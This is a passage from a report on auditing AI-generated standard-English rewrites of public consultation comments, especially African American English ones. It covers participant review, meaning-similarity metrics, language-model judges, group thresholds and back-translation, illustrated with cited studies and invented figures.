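The authority first has to decide when to ask. At submission, the participant remembers what she meant and is still on the page, so the authority doesn't need her contact details. Weeks later, it has to contact her and get her interested in a comment she may have forgotten. Workshops with 71 members of the public for the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) suggested that consultations matter little to most people in everyday life. People in the workshops also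 wanted the department to monitor the quality of AI output and be open about using it, and a review step at submission helps with both.

Asking at submission also has drawbacks. Participants must wait for the model to produce the rewrite. Some may approve anything in order to finish, and others may leave. In the chatbot experiment, which had fewer than 700 people in each group, 88 dropped out of the version that asked them to confirm categories and 43 dropped out of the version without follow-up questions. Yet when Barari and colleagues estimated the effect of each question separately, they found no increase in dropout from confirmation. The authority can avoid most of the risk by saving the original comment before showing the rewrite, so that it still has the comment if a participant closes the page without reviewing.

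Showing the participant only the rewrite puts her in the official's position, but she then has to rely on memory to spot what has changed. Showing the original beside it is usually better because it makes the change from "be late" to "was late" visible. However, it could also embarrass her. Some of Hagens and colleagues' interviewees, who were senior professionals, disliked seeing their own grammar, and a participant may take a standard English version next to her AAE comment as a correction. The wording can make clear that the software's work is under review: "Our software rewrote your comment so that it could sort it. Did it get your meaning right?"

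She then needs a way to answer, and each answer should have a definite consequence:

- Approve. The authority uses the rewrite and records that she approved it.
- Edit. The authority uses her version and keeps the original and the model's rewrite, so that auditors can see what she changed.
- Reject. The rewrite is wrong, but she does not have to repair it. Someone who knows the dialect reads the original and writes a new version.
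- Use my own words. A person sorts the original, and no rewrite goes forward.

The last two look alike but give the auditor different information. A participant may want her own words in the record even when the rewrite is accurate, so the auditor should not count that choice as an error. The option also requires staff to handle comments left in participants' own words. If officials read those comments last, declining the rewrite puts the participant at a disadvantage.

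### Asking questions that "yes" cannot answer

"Is this correct?" is the easiest question to write, but also the easiest for participants to answer without reading the rewrite. "Does this say you oppose the closure?" is better because participants have to look for a particular claim, but it still encourages them to say yes. In the choice-blindness experiment, interviewers read the reversed position back to each participant in almost this form ("so you do agree that…?"), and participants still failed to notice more than half of the reversals.

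A question with balanced choices gives no hint of the expected answer. The form could ask, "Does the rewrite say that you support the closure, oppose it, or neither?" Better still, it could ask for the participant's position before she sees the rewrite, and the authority could then compare the two. For the comment about the 14 bus, the form would ask whether the bus was late once, is often late, or something else. If she picks "often" and the rewrite describes one occasion, the authority has found the error even if she later approves the rewrite.

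Letting the model that wrote the rewrite also write these questions is risky. If it read "be late" as a single event, it might ask the participant which day the bus was late. Fixed questions avoid this. The authority knows in advance which routes it proposes to cut, so it can ask every participant for their position on the cuts and whether the problem they describe is a regular one. Fixed questions will miss errors in details such as a fare or who told whom about a broken ramp, so a text box is also useful. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) asked its interviewees whether they agreed, disagreed or neither with each finding, and then asked them to comment whatever their answer. Of the 20 people invited, 16 took part. If a participant ticks "approve" but writes that she is tired of waiting every single week, her comment shows the auditor what the rewrite left out.

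### Silence and access

Most people will not answer a later request, so the authority needs a rule for handling non-replies. Counting them as approvals is convenient but misleading. If 15% of the 2,400 AAE writers in the invented consultation replied, 2,040 rewrites would be listed as approved by people who never replied. If non-replies counted as rejections, someone would have to read all 2,040. It is more honest to record these rewrites as unreviewed, rely on the other checks for them, and report approvals and non-replies separately.

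The people a rewrite is most likely to misrepresent may also find it hardest to review. A participant with low literacy may have dictated her comment to a relative or a member of staff, and two columns of text will not help her. The authority can offer a recording of both versions or a phone call, with the same balanced questions. For people without email, it can send a paper form and a reply envelope, as the HIV study did, but it must check the address, because a letter to the wrong person would disclose someone else's comment. Having a helper ask the questions in person adds some pressure to agree, since it's harder to tell a friendly official that the authority has got something wrong than to tick a box saying so. The helper should read out every choice and avoid saying which one the model picked.

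### Finding out whether approval means anything

Participants' approval may reflect politeness or deference more than accuracy, and the evidence so far supports this serious objection to sign-off. Warning people does not seem to solve the problem. Röttger and colleagues ran a second study with 669 new writers and told some of them, twice, that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme or has other effects that writers dislike. The warnings made no reliable difference to how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it to their own.

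An authority could require every participant to change something in the rewrite before continuing. This would stop people from clicking straight through, but participants with accurate rewrites would have to invent a change, and the habits of Hagens and colleagues' interviewees suggest that they would adjust the wording. Auditors would then have to read thousands of trivial edits. It makes more sense to require participants to restate their main point in a few words before they see the rewrite. They can do this whether or not the rewrite is accurate, and an auditor can compare the restatement with the rewrite.

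Content questions address deference more directly, because participants can't answer them correctly by agreeing with everything. But they show only whether an answer matches the rewrite, and participants sometimes misread the questions. To learn how often people notice a faulty rewrite, the authority has to show them some that it knows are faulty.

An auditor can measure how often participants catch bad rewrites by planting errors. For example, if 200 AAE writers each saw a rewrite containing one serious error of a kind the model really makes, and 100 of them objected, the detection rate would be 50%, give or take about 7 percentage points. Another group would see rewrites that dialect speakers had already found faithful, and the share who objected would be the false alarm rate. The planted errors should include changes of time and aspect as well as reversed positions, because participants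 would seem more careful than they are if every error were an obvious reversal.

Planting an error in a rewrite means that a public body deliberately misstates what a citizen told it, so the practice needs strict limits. The authority should reveal the error as soon as the participant answers, show her the proper rewrite, and keep the planted one out of every later stage. It should not wait until the end of the consultation, because Hall and colleagues could not rule out that some people would have kept their reversed opinions if the experimenters had not explained the trick. An authority that doubts whether the public would accept planted errors can run the test beforehand with paid volunteers who have agreed to it, though they may read more carefully because they expect a test.

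Planted errors are much better suited to review at submission than to review by email. If only 15% of people answer an email, the authority would have to send faulty rewrites to about 1,330 of the 2,400 AAE writers to get 200 answers.

### How many errors sign-off would catch

The invented consultation has 192 serious errors among the rewrites of its AAE comments. Suppose the authority emails every AAE writer a few weeks later and 15% respond. About 29 of those 360 people will have a rewrite with a serious error. If half of them notice, sign-off catches about 14 of the 192 errors, which gives it a sensitivity (the share of serious errors that a check flags) of 7.5%.

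For review at submission, the table below assumes that 90% of participants complete the step. It uses the same detection rate first, then a lower one for people in a hurry to finish.

| Design (all figures invented) | AAE writers who review | Faulty rewrites among theirs | Share they notice | Errors caught, out of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email weeks later | 360 | 29 | half | 14 |
| Step in the submission form | 2,160 | 173 | half | 86 |
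| Step in the submission form, hurried readers | 2,160 | 173 | a quarter | 43 |

In this comparison, how many participants respond matters more than how carefully they read. Even if haste halves the detection rate, review at submission catches three times as many errors as review by email. The detection rate at submission would have to fall to about 8% for the two designs to catch the same number. But even the best case in the table leaves 106 serious errors in the record, so neither design can correct the AAE comments without other checks.

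Asking participants to approve the rewrites also gives the auditors more to read. If the 360 people who answered the email made edits as often as the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues, about 83 rewrites would come back changed, and at most about 14 of those edits would correct a serious error.

The authority can also use the answers to estimate the number of errors if it knows the detection rate. If participants detect half of the errors, 14 reports imply that about 8% of the 360 reviewed rewrites contain one. With so few reports, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 12% by chance alone. The estimate also applies only to people who answered. Someone whose comment the model badly misread might be more likely to reply, out of annoyance, or less likely, because she found the rewrite hard to follow.

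Unequal response rates would make the result less fair as well as less certain. Suppose that 30% of the 34,000 participants in the largest group answer the email, compared with 15% of AAE writers, and that half of the respondents whose rewrites contain a serious error notice it. Asking for approval would then correct 15% of the serious errors in the largest group's comments and 7.5% of those in AAE comments. The total number of errors would fall, but AAE writers would go from being eight times as likely as the largest group to have their views misrecorded to almost nine times as likely.

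## Scoring rewrites automatically for sameness of meaning

Even the best sign-off design in the invented consultation leaves 106 of the 192 serious errors in AAE rewrites uncorrected. An automatic score can cover all 40,000 comments because nobody has to reply. The authority runs a semantic-equivalence metric on each original and its rewrite, and sends low-scoring pairs to a human reviewer. This works only if rewrites with serious errors score lower than faithful ones, and with dialect comments they often don't.

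### Counting shared words

The simplest metrics count the words that the rewrite shares with the original. ROUGE-1 divides this count by the number of words in the rewrite to get precision and by the number of words in the original to get recall, then combines the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

"The 14 be late when I got work" has eight words, and the faulty rewrite "The 14 bus was late when I had work" has nine. They share six, so precision is 6/9, recall is 6/8 and F1 is 0.71. The faithful rewrite, "The 14 is usually late when I have work", also has nine words and shares the same six with the original, so it scores 0.71 too.

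Word overlap can score a wrong rewrite higher than a correct one. The participant who wrote "Y'all can keep that new route" doesn't want the route. "You should keep the new route" shares three of six words with her comment and scores 0.50, while "I don't want the new route" shares two and scores 0.33.

Scores on real text vary just as much for reasons unrelated to fidelity. When Deas and colleagues had AAE speakers write careful standard English versions of AAE texts, ROUGE-1 between the two averaged 77.4 out of 100. It was 85.3 for Reddit comments but 65.9 for tweets, where AAE features seemed to be more frequent. A threshold of 70 would therefore flag the average tweet's careful human rewrite. The untouched originals also tended to score higher against the human versions than the models' rewrites did, so a model would tend to score better by leaving the dialect alone.

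Word counts catch large cuts and additions. It is worth checking separately that every figure, date and route number in the original appears in the rewrite, since changing route 14 to route 41 is an error whatever dialect the author used.

### Comparing vectors

Embedding metrics compare the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent texts. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A result near 1 means the vectors point in nearly the same direction. When each comment is represented by one vector, cosine similarity tends to catch a change of subject, such as a complaint about fares becoming one about drivers. It tends to miss a changed tense, a swapped actor or a lost negation, because the subject and most of the words stay the same.

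BERTScore uses a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and computes it in context. For each token in the rewrite, the program finds the most similar token in the original, and then it repeats the search in the other direction:

- Precision is the average, over the rewrite's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity with any token in the original.
- Recall is the average, over the original's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity with any token in the rewrite.
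- F1 combines them with the same formula as before.

Added content lowers precision, and dropped content lowers recall. A synonym lowers the scores only slightly, which is an advantage over counting matching words. But averaging hides small changes. If the rewrite of a 20-token comment loses only the word "not", the other 19 tokens still have close matches, and recall falls by about 0.05 at most.

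Such scores can be poor at tracking small changes that matter. *RoMe* (2022), which proposes a rival metric, compared each metric's scores with human ratings of meaning for texts in which names of people or things had been replaced. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.04 for BLEU, another word-overlap score, 0.07 for BERTScore, and only 0.19 for the new metric.

Dialect adds another difficulty, because a metric has to ignore differences of form but still detect differences of meaning. Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023), in *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, tested whether existing metrics could do this. They took pairs of sentences, one in US English and one with a feature of Indian English, such as "as recently as April" and "recently only in April". A language model then wrote a third version with a different meaning, such as "as recently as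 May", and a researcher checked that the meaning had changed. A metric succeeded if it scored the Indian English version as closer to the US sentence than the version with the changed meaning. For Portuguese and Mandarin, the researchers used human translations into two regional varieties of each language.

| Metric | English | Portuguese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word sequences) | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
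| chrF (character sequences) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| YiSi (embeddings) | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| PRISM (trained model) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| BLEURT (model trained on human ratings) | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Largest metric trained for the study | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Guessing would succeed half the time, and no existing metric did reliably better on English. Sun and colleagues also tried an extra training stage to teach the model to recognise regional varieties. This helped a mid-sized model in Portuguese and Mandarin, but the largest model scored 0.57 on English with or without it. Because the researchers deliberately chose obvious changes of meaning, a metric that misses them is certainly unreliable on dialect, but even one that catches them might miss "be late" becoming "was late".

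Many people also write dialect without fixed spellings. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2023) describes a Swiss German test that uses pairs of correct translations, A and B, which differ in spelling, and a copy, C, with a changed meaning. In one example, the change meant that six staff members had been punished because of their injuries instead of treated for them. A metric with scores s succeeded if the gap between its scores for the two correct translations was smaller than the gap between the lower of those scores and its score for C: |s(A) − s(B)| < min(s(A), s(B)) − s(C).

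Existing metrics succeeded in only 12% to 31% of cases. The paper compares this with a chance rate of 50%, which seems too high. To succeed, a metric must rank C last of three, with a wider gap between second and third than between first and second. Random scores would do this about one time in six, so the better metrics beat chance, but they still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

These metrics are more useful for comparing systems than for judging individual sentences. Across ten systems translating into the Bern dialect, scores from COMET-Kiwi, one of the metrics in the Swiss German test, had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. For individual sentences, the correlation was 0.15, though on a different correlation measure. An authority can use average scores to choose between two rewriting prompts, but to find the 192 faulty AAE rewrites it needs scores that are accurate for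 individual comments.

### Testing entailment and comparing answers

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts are equivalent when each entails the other, so an entailment metric uses a model to estimate the probability that the original entails the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite entails the original. The score is the lower of the two.

The invented comment "Move the stop if y'all put a bench there" shows why both directions matter. Requests are neither true nor false, so the program first turns them into statements about what the writer wants. Suppose the rewrite drops the condition and says only that the writer wants the stop moved. Someone who wants it moved regardless also wants it moved if there is a bench, so the rewrite entails the original. But the original does not entail the rewrite, and the lower probability reveals the missing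 condition.

Entailment checks are good at catching added facts and changes to negations and conditions, which similarity scores tend to miss. Most entailment models also report contradictions, so the authority can review reversed positions first. The method is weaker on strength of feeling, because "I'm begging y'all" and "I would prefer" can both imply the same statement about what the writer wants. It can also flag harmless omissions, since strict equivalence allows no loss of detail.

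The model still has to interpret the original correctly. In the EnDive tests by Gupta and colleagues, one set of questions is about whether a conclusion follows from stated facts, which is close to testing entailment. DeepSeek-v3 answered 73.61% of these questions correctly in standard English and 62.27% in AAE. On another set, with yes/no logic questions, it did slightly better in AAE (77.45% against 75.63%). So the effect of dialect on entailment seems to depend on the text, and an authority would have to measure it on the comments it receives.

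A question-answering metric compares the original and the rewrite one question at a time. One model writes questions from the original, such as "How many fares does the writer pay?", and another answers each question twice, once from each text. The score is the share of answers that match. The first model also has to write questions from the rewrite, or the metric will miss added content. This method tends to catch changes in numbers, places and who did what, but it misses anything that no question covers, such as sarcasm.

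In *AAVENUE*, Gupta, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested how well models answer questions about texts in AAE. On questions that require combining several sentences, three GPT models scored 12.5 to 16.2 percentage points lower when the text was in AAE, and two Gemini models scored 13.4 and 14.0 points lower. On yes/no questions about a passage, all five scored only 1.6 to 3.6 points lower. GPT-4o-mini had written the AAE versions, and its translations may have left out some of the answers. In the later EnDive tests, DeepSeek-v3's score fell by about two points on the multi-sentence questions.

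Models mostly got different questions wrong in AAE than in standard English. This causes false alarms in a metric that compares answers. The model may misunderstand the original but answer correctly from a faithful rewrite, and the auditor then mistakes the mismatch for an error in the rewrite. Short yes/no questions should reduce the problem.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can also compare the two texts directly. Given the original, the rewrite and a definition of serious error, it returns a verdict with a reason. This is the most flexible metric because the model can apply that definition, ignore changes that are only dialectal, and in principle detect sarcasm or lost urgency. However, its verdicts depend heavily on the prompt.

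The fluency prompt that Gupta and colleagues used for EnDive shows how a prompt can undo this advantage. It covers both fluency and preserved meaning but requests a single score from 1 to 7, "focused on fluency, but keep meaning in mind". A fluent rewrite that reverses the participant's position could score well on that scale, so an auditor needs a separate judgment of meaning.

Like other metrics, judges are weak on individual texts. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports one evaluation in which judges that mark translation errors were 83% to 88% accurate in comparing whole translation systems, but only about 51% to 55% accurate on individual segments. Their precision in marking major errors was about 3% to 12%, so most of those marks did not match the human annotators' marks. An authority that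 relied on such marks would spend most of its reviewing time on false alarms.

A judge can even change its verdict when the same two texts are shown in a different order. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a small open model by having it choose between responses and deliberately damaged copies, with each pair shown in both orders. In English its accuracy was 81.5%, but its order consistency was only 0.63. The test used ten English responses and a compressed model with 7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the best judges now available. Still, running each comparison in both orders is a simple precaution, and a person should review any pair whose verdict changes.

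*DialectLLM* (2026) tested whether several automatic judges, supplied with human annotations, could tell if generated text was valid for a given dialect. It found the judges "suboptimal" and advised using their scores only for relative comparisons. Checking whether text fits a dialect is different from checking whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, but a judge needs to know the dialect for both.

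### When the scorer makes the rewriter's mistake

Every metric except word counting relies on a model to interpret the original, and that model may misread it in the same way as the rewriting model. Suppose the rewriter misreads "be late" as describing one late bus and writes "was late". An entailment model that makes the same mistake will find that each text follows from the other, and a judge model that makes it will report no error, so a high score shows only that the models interpreted the comment the same way.

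A judge's overall accuracy does not show how often this happens. In the invented consultation, the rewriter makes serious errors in 8% of AAE comments. Suppose that a judge also misreads 8% of them:

- If its mistakes are unrelated to the rewriter's, it misreads only about 15 of the 192 comments that the rewriter got wrong, and it can catch the other 177 errors.
- If both models struggle with the same grammar, it might misread 96 of those 192 comments, plus 96 others. It can then catch only 96 errors.

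The judge reads 92% of AAE comments correctly in both cases, so the auditor can tell the cases apart only by testing the judge on errors the rewriter actually made.

A score can be high mainly because it has the same source as the text it is scoring, as a study of Korean dialects shows. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) trained models to write dialect from artificial examples, which a program made by inserting words from a list of dialect forms. The metric counted dialect words in the models' output. When the program could use the words that the metric counted, the artificial examples appeared to give 91.8% of the improvement that real dialect data gave. When Han withheld those words from the program, the figure fell to 8.1%, while three measures that did not depend on the list stayed about the same. The size of the drop does not carry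 over to rewrites, where the system and its scorer might share a misunderstanding of grammar rather than a word list.

The same doubt applies to the customer-service study by Arbuzov and colleagues. Normalisation raised precision by 9.8 to 15.8 percentage points when the labels came from the model that also wrote the statements, but with human labels it found only one more call.

The evidence that models favour their own writing is mixed here. In AAVENUE, GPT-4o-mini chose its own AAE versions of reading passages over rule-based ones 88.79% of the time. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose GPT-4o-mini's versions even more often (94.51% and 93.85%), although on three of the eight other sets of texts GPT-4o-mini chose its own versions more often than the other two GPT models did. In EnDive, GPT-4o gave some of its own AAE versions an average of 6.83 out of 7 for fluency. Native speakers who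 checked 120 of the translations also rated them highly, with averages of at least 6.02 for faithfulness, fluency and formality. A model's approval of its own work can therefore be justified on average, but the greater danger for an audit is that the model approves its rewrites of the comments it misinterpreted.

### Setting a threshold for each speaker group

To use a score as a check, the authority has to choose a threshold and flag every pair below it. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also flags more faithful rewrites. The authority can set it separately for each speaker group:

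1. Collect pairs from the group that adjudicators who know the dialect have labelled as containing a serious error or not.
2. Score every pair with the metric.
3. For each possible threshold, work out the sensitivity (the share of serious errors flagged) and the false alarm rate (the share of faithful pairs flagged).
4. Choose the lowest threshold that reaches the sensitivity the authority wants.
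5. Measure both rates again on labelled pairs that played no part in the choice, because a threshold usually looks better on the data that produced it.

The table below shows invented results for a score from 0 to 100. In each group, adjudicators labelled 50 serious errors and 200 faithful rewrites, counting minor changes as faithful.

| Flag pairs scoring below (invented) | AAE errors flagged | Faithful AAE rewrites flagged | Largest group's errors flagged | Largest group's faithful rewrites flagged |
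|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| 80 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| 90 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 48 of 50 (96%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

At every threshold, the metric misses more errors in rewrites of African American English (AAE) comments than in rewrites of the largest group's comments, and it also wrongly flags more faithful AAE rewrites. Faithful AAE rewrites score low because their wording has to change more, while some faulty ones score high because the scorer makes the same mistake as the rewriter. Most comments in the largest group need little rewriting, so their faithful rewrites stay close to the originals and errors are easier to detect.

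Suppose the authority uses a cutoff of 70 for everyone and staff correct every error the check flags. They would correct about 77 of the 192 AAE errors and leave 115, which is 4.8% of AAE comments. In the largest group they would correct 272 of 340 and leave 68, or 0.2%. Before the check, AAE writers were eight times as likely as the largest group to have their views misrecorded. Afterwards they would be 24 times as likely, even though the check reduced errors in both groups.

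Raising the AAE threshold to 90 while keeping 70 for the largest group gives both groups a sensitivity of 80%. This leaves about 38 errors undetected in AAE comments and brings the ratio back to eight. But it also flags about 1,214 AAE rewrites that have no serious error, so staff would need to read 57% of all AAE comments. A separate threshold lets the authority trade missed errors for more staff reading, but it doesn't make the metric better at distinguishing good AAE rewrites from bad ones.

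Equal sensitivity also leaves the groups with unequal error rates, because AAE comments start with many more errors. To bring the AAE error rate down to the 0.2% that remains in the largest group, the check would have to catch 97.5% of AAE errors. None of the thresholds in the table comes close, and at that sensitivity it would probably be simpler to have people read every AAE comment.

At the invented rates, the authority would need to label about 625 randomly chosen AAE pairs to find 50 serious errors for setting a threshold, and about 5,000 pairs to find as many in the largest group. Adjudicators could write some faulty rewrites themselves, but these may be easier to catch than the model's own mistakes. Even with 50 errors, a measured sensitivity of 80% would leave the true figure anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths. The authority would also need separate labelled pairs for second-language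 writers, since a threshold suited to AAE may be wrong for them.

### Making shared mistakes less likely

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. *DiaLLM* (2026) used Phi-4 because it was outside the families being evaluated, and also had two native or near-native speakers of each dialect assess the output. A judge from a different family may avoid some of the rewriter's individual habits, but it can still have the same gaps in its knowledge of AAE. Deas and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.07% of documents in a large web collection used for training reflect AAE. In their own tests, models from both Google and OpenAI misread existential *it*. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, all six open models tested, from several developers, preferred to continue AAE text in standard English.

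*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared the changes that training on different texts would make to nine base models. The changes for a text in African American English (AAE) and its standard English equivalent differed about as much as those for the standard text and a copy with 15% of its characters deleted. This makes it harder to assume that switching from one of these models to another will give an independent reading, though it doesn't show that all nine misunderstood AAE.

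An authority can directly measure how independent its judges are. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes a suitable design with eight judges from two families. It measures how strongly the judges' errors are correlated, and also the "jury gain", which is how much better the judges do when their verdicts are combined. For an audit, it would be enough to give two judges the same known errors and count how many at least one of them catches. If each catches half of the 192 invented AAE errors, together they could catch anywhere from 96 to all 192. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would catch about 144.

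Training a metric on the dialect addresses the cause more directly. Aepli and colleagues trained a model on 500,000 Swiss German sentences before training it as a metric. Its success rate rose from 22% to 32% for the Bern dialect and from 23% to 35% for Zurich. The improvement is useful, but the metric still failed on about two-thirds of cases.

Asking the judge about each element separately can help even if its knowledge of the dialect is imperfect. Instead of asking whether two texts mean the same, the program asks about one text at a time:

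- Position: does the writer support the proposal, oppose it, or neither?
- Actor: who did what, and to whom?
- Time: did it happen once, does it happen regularly, or has it gone on for a long time?
- Condition: does the writer's position depend on anything?

Each question needs "unclear" as a possible answer, so that the judge doesn't have to guess whether the *been* in "I been riding the 14" was stressed. The program should ask about the original without showing the judge the rewrite, because a fluent "was late" could influence how the judge interprets "be late". The program then compares the answers and flags any difference. With one request for each original and one for each rewrite, 40,000 comments would take 80,000 requests.

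The question about time seems the most likely to help with AAE grammar. De Timmerman and colleagues found that recent models identified every example of habitual *be* when the prompt named and defined it, but also reported it where it was absent. A judge that would accept "was late" in a general comparison might therefore answer "regularly" when a question points it to the verb. That gain is unproven for rewrites, and the four questions still miss changes in quantity, feeling and tone. The authority could add questions about these, but each one could also produce false alarms.

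Requiring quotations makes unsupported additions easier to find. The judge lists every claim in the rewrite and quotes the words in the original that support it, and a simple program checks that the quoted words appear there. In the invented rewrite "Please restore the 22, which many residents rely on", the judge would find nothing to quote for the claim about residents. To catch omissions, the judge also has to list every claim in the original and quote the words in the rewrite that express it. This would show that the rewrite had dropped the request to leave the fare alone.

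The judge can quote a comment accurately and still use the quotation to support a wrong interpretation. For "The 14 bus was late", it can quote "The 14 be late", and for ChatGPT's invented "time in juvenile detention", it can quote "since a juvi". The program would accept both quotations. But quotations make flagged comments quicker to review. With "be late" beside "was late", a reader who knows AAE can see the mistake without searching the whole comment.

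## Translating the rewrite back into the dialect

Automatic scores do badly on AAE comments partly because they compare texts in two varieties. A round trip avoids this by translating the rewrite back, so that both texts in the comparison are in AAE:

1. A model rewrites the original in standard English, which the authority needs anyway.
2. A model that cannot see the original translates the rewrite into AAE. Its output is the reconstruction.
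3. A program or a person compares the reconstruction with the original.

Suppose the model rewrites "The 14 be late when I got work" as "The 14 bus was late when I had work". Translating this back into AAE will probably keep "was late". AAE has both "be late" and "was late", with different meanings, so the mismatch points to an error, not just a difference between dialects.

### Wrong rewrites that come back right

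Comparing the original comment with the back-translated version shows only the combined effect of the two translations. The second translation can hide an error in the first or introduce a new one.

| Original (invented) | Rewrite | Reconstruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 14 be late when I got work." | "The 14 bus was late when I had work." | "The 14 was late when I had work." | Error caught |
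| "They been cut the Sunday bus." | "They have just cut the Sunday bus." | "They been cut the Sunday bus." | Error missed |
| "It's no bench at Grant Street." | "It is not a bench at Grant Street." | "It ain't no bench at Grant Street." | Error missed |
| "They been cut the Sunday bus." | "They cut the Sunday bus a long time ago." | "They cut the Sunday bus way back." | Possible false alarm |
| "The 14 be late when I got work." | "The 14 is usually late when I have work." | "The 14 late when I got work." | False alarm |

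The rewrite "have just cut" comes from a wrong rule for *been*, which the model also applies when translating back, so the mistake cancels out. The check misses the error about the bench even without a wrong rule on the way back. The word-for-word rewrite has the wrong meaning, but translating it back word for word gives a sentence that AAE speakers use to mean that there is no bench.

The check is more likely to miss lost meaning when the model guesses. Habitual *be* is one of the best-known features of AAE, so a model asked to write AAE may insert it whether or not the rewrite calls for it. From "The 14 bus was late when I had work" it might produce "The 14 be late when I had work", accidentally restoring the habitual meaning that the rewrite had lost. A model that has memorised a text can also restore it from a poor translation. If both steps take place in the same conversation, the model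 can copy the original, so the second step needs a fresh session containing only the rewrite.

The false alarms have two causes. First, several AAE sentences can share one standard translation, so a faithful rewrite may come back in different words, such as "way back" for *been*. Counting shared words would then raise a false alarm, though comparing meanings might not. Second, the back-translation can introduce an error, as in the last row, where the rewrite is right but the back-translation loses the habitual meaning.

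### The dispute in survey research

Survey researchers have used this method, called back-translation, for more than fifty years to check translated questionnaires. They usually trace it to an experiment by Brislin (1970) at the University of Guam, in which 94 bilinguals representing ten languages translated or back-translated six essays. The language and the essay's subject and difficulty all affected translation quality. A round trip tested on one kind of text may therefore not work as well on another.

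Sinaiko and Brislin (1973) wrote that the main advantage of back-translation is that the person evaluating the translation doesn't have to know the language it is in. They warned that an incompetent back-translator can misinterpret a perfect translation and a good one "can 'correct' a poor translation", so they wanted researchers always to use other tests as well.

That advantage disappears in a consultation. A survey researcher can compare her questionnaire with the back-translation because both are in her own language, but an official who reads only standard English may misread both the original AAE comment and its reconstruction. Someone who knows AAE well enough to compare those two doesn't need the reconstruction, because she can compare the original with the rewrite directly. The round trip is therefore mainly useful for helping software choose which comments a person should read.

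The best direct evidence on how well back-translation identifies translation problems comes from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Behr had more people repeat the comparison between the original questions and the back-translations, and they did not consistently find the same flaws. She then compared the results with native speakers' checks of the translations. Back-translation had found some real problems, but it had also produced quite a number of false alarms and missed many other problems.

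Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example of each outcome:

- A question about charities mentioned "campaigning", and the back-translation said "election campaigning". This exposed a real mistake.
- "I have felt downhearted and depressed" came back as "I've felt low and depressed", which looks fine. But the German version used *depressiv*, a word closer to the illness than to a low mood.
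- "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which looks like a mistake although the translation was sound.

The word *depressiv* is the most worrying of these for a consultation, because it changes the strength of a feeling and the back-translation does not show the change. If a model turned "I'm tired of this bus" into "I am exhausted by this bus", the back-translation could easily use "tired" again.

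### Round trips between machines

Researchers in machine translation had a similar argument. Somers (2005), in *Round-trip Translation*, found that a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" could come back as perfect English. He also found almost no correlation between BLEU scores for the outward translation and for the full round trip, according to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking multilingual machinery manuals. By contrast, *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) found that round-trip scores from neural systems did help predict the quality of the outward translation. It attributes the older failures to copying, in which an older system could leave a word untranslated and then return it unchanged.

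Normalisation may bring the copying problem back, because AAE and standard English share most of their words. In tests by Deas and colleagues, Flan-T5 left "He faded" unchanged. That output would pass a round trip perfectly but still be unclear to a reader of standard English. An auditor should therefore check whether the rewrite changed anything before treating a successful round trip as evidence that it kept the meaning.

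Even the more favourable results apply mainly to averages. *INVAR-Agri* reports that round-trip scores based on meaning correlate well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. It also summarises two studies of people using back-translation. In one, back-translation made 52 users more confident without improving their translations. In the other, with physicians, it caught a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than an automatic estimate of translation quality did. Back-translation can therefore reveal a dangerous error that a score misses, but it may also lead an official to trust a bad rewrite.

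Three papers from 2026 use round trips to test language models, and each is useful for an audit. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), a model edits a document and then follows a second instruction to undo the edit, and the researchers compare the result with the original. The paper says that this measures the whole round trip, which should ideally restore the original document. That standard is fair when the second instruction reverses a known edit, but a dialect rewrite has no exact reverse, because the standard English sentence doesn't record which of several AAE wordings the participant chose.

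*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) addresses the risk that a model will guess at the original instead of translating the text it is given. GPT-5.5 translated 3,000 English versions of Pali passages back into Pali. Its instructions were to translate the meaning of the English, avoid reconstructing the unseen source, and preserve names, places, numbers, negation and who did what. A consultation could use almost the same prompt, with time and conditions added to the list, though a model may still draw on what it remembers or expects. The paper scores the result by how much of the source's wording survives, which would suit AAE comments less well because their spelling varies.

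*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has judges score each English sentence from 1 to 5 after it has been translated into another language and back. A note written in advance states which meaning has to survive. In one example, the speaker avoids calling someone a liar but implies it, and a returned sentence that keeps the denial but loses the implied accusation scores only 3. Nobody could write such a note for each of 40,000 comments, but an auditor could ask the same fixed questions about the original and the reconstruction, such as whether the bus is regularly late, rather than judge whether the two look alike.

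### The largest round trip in AAE

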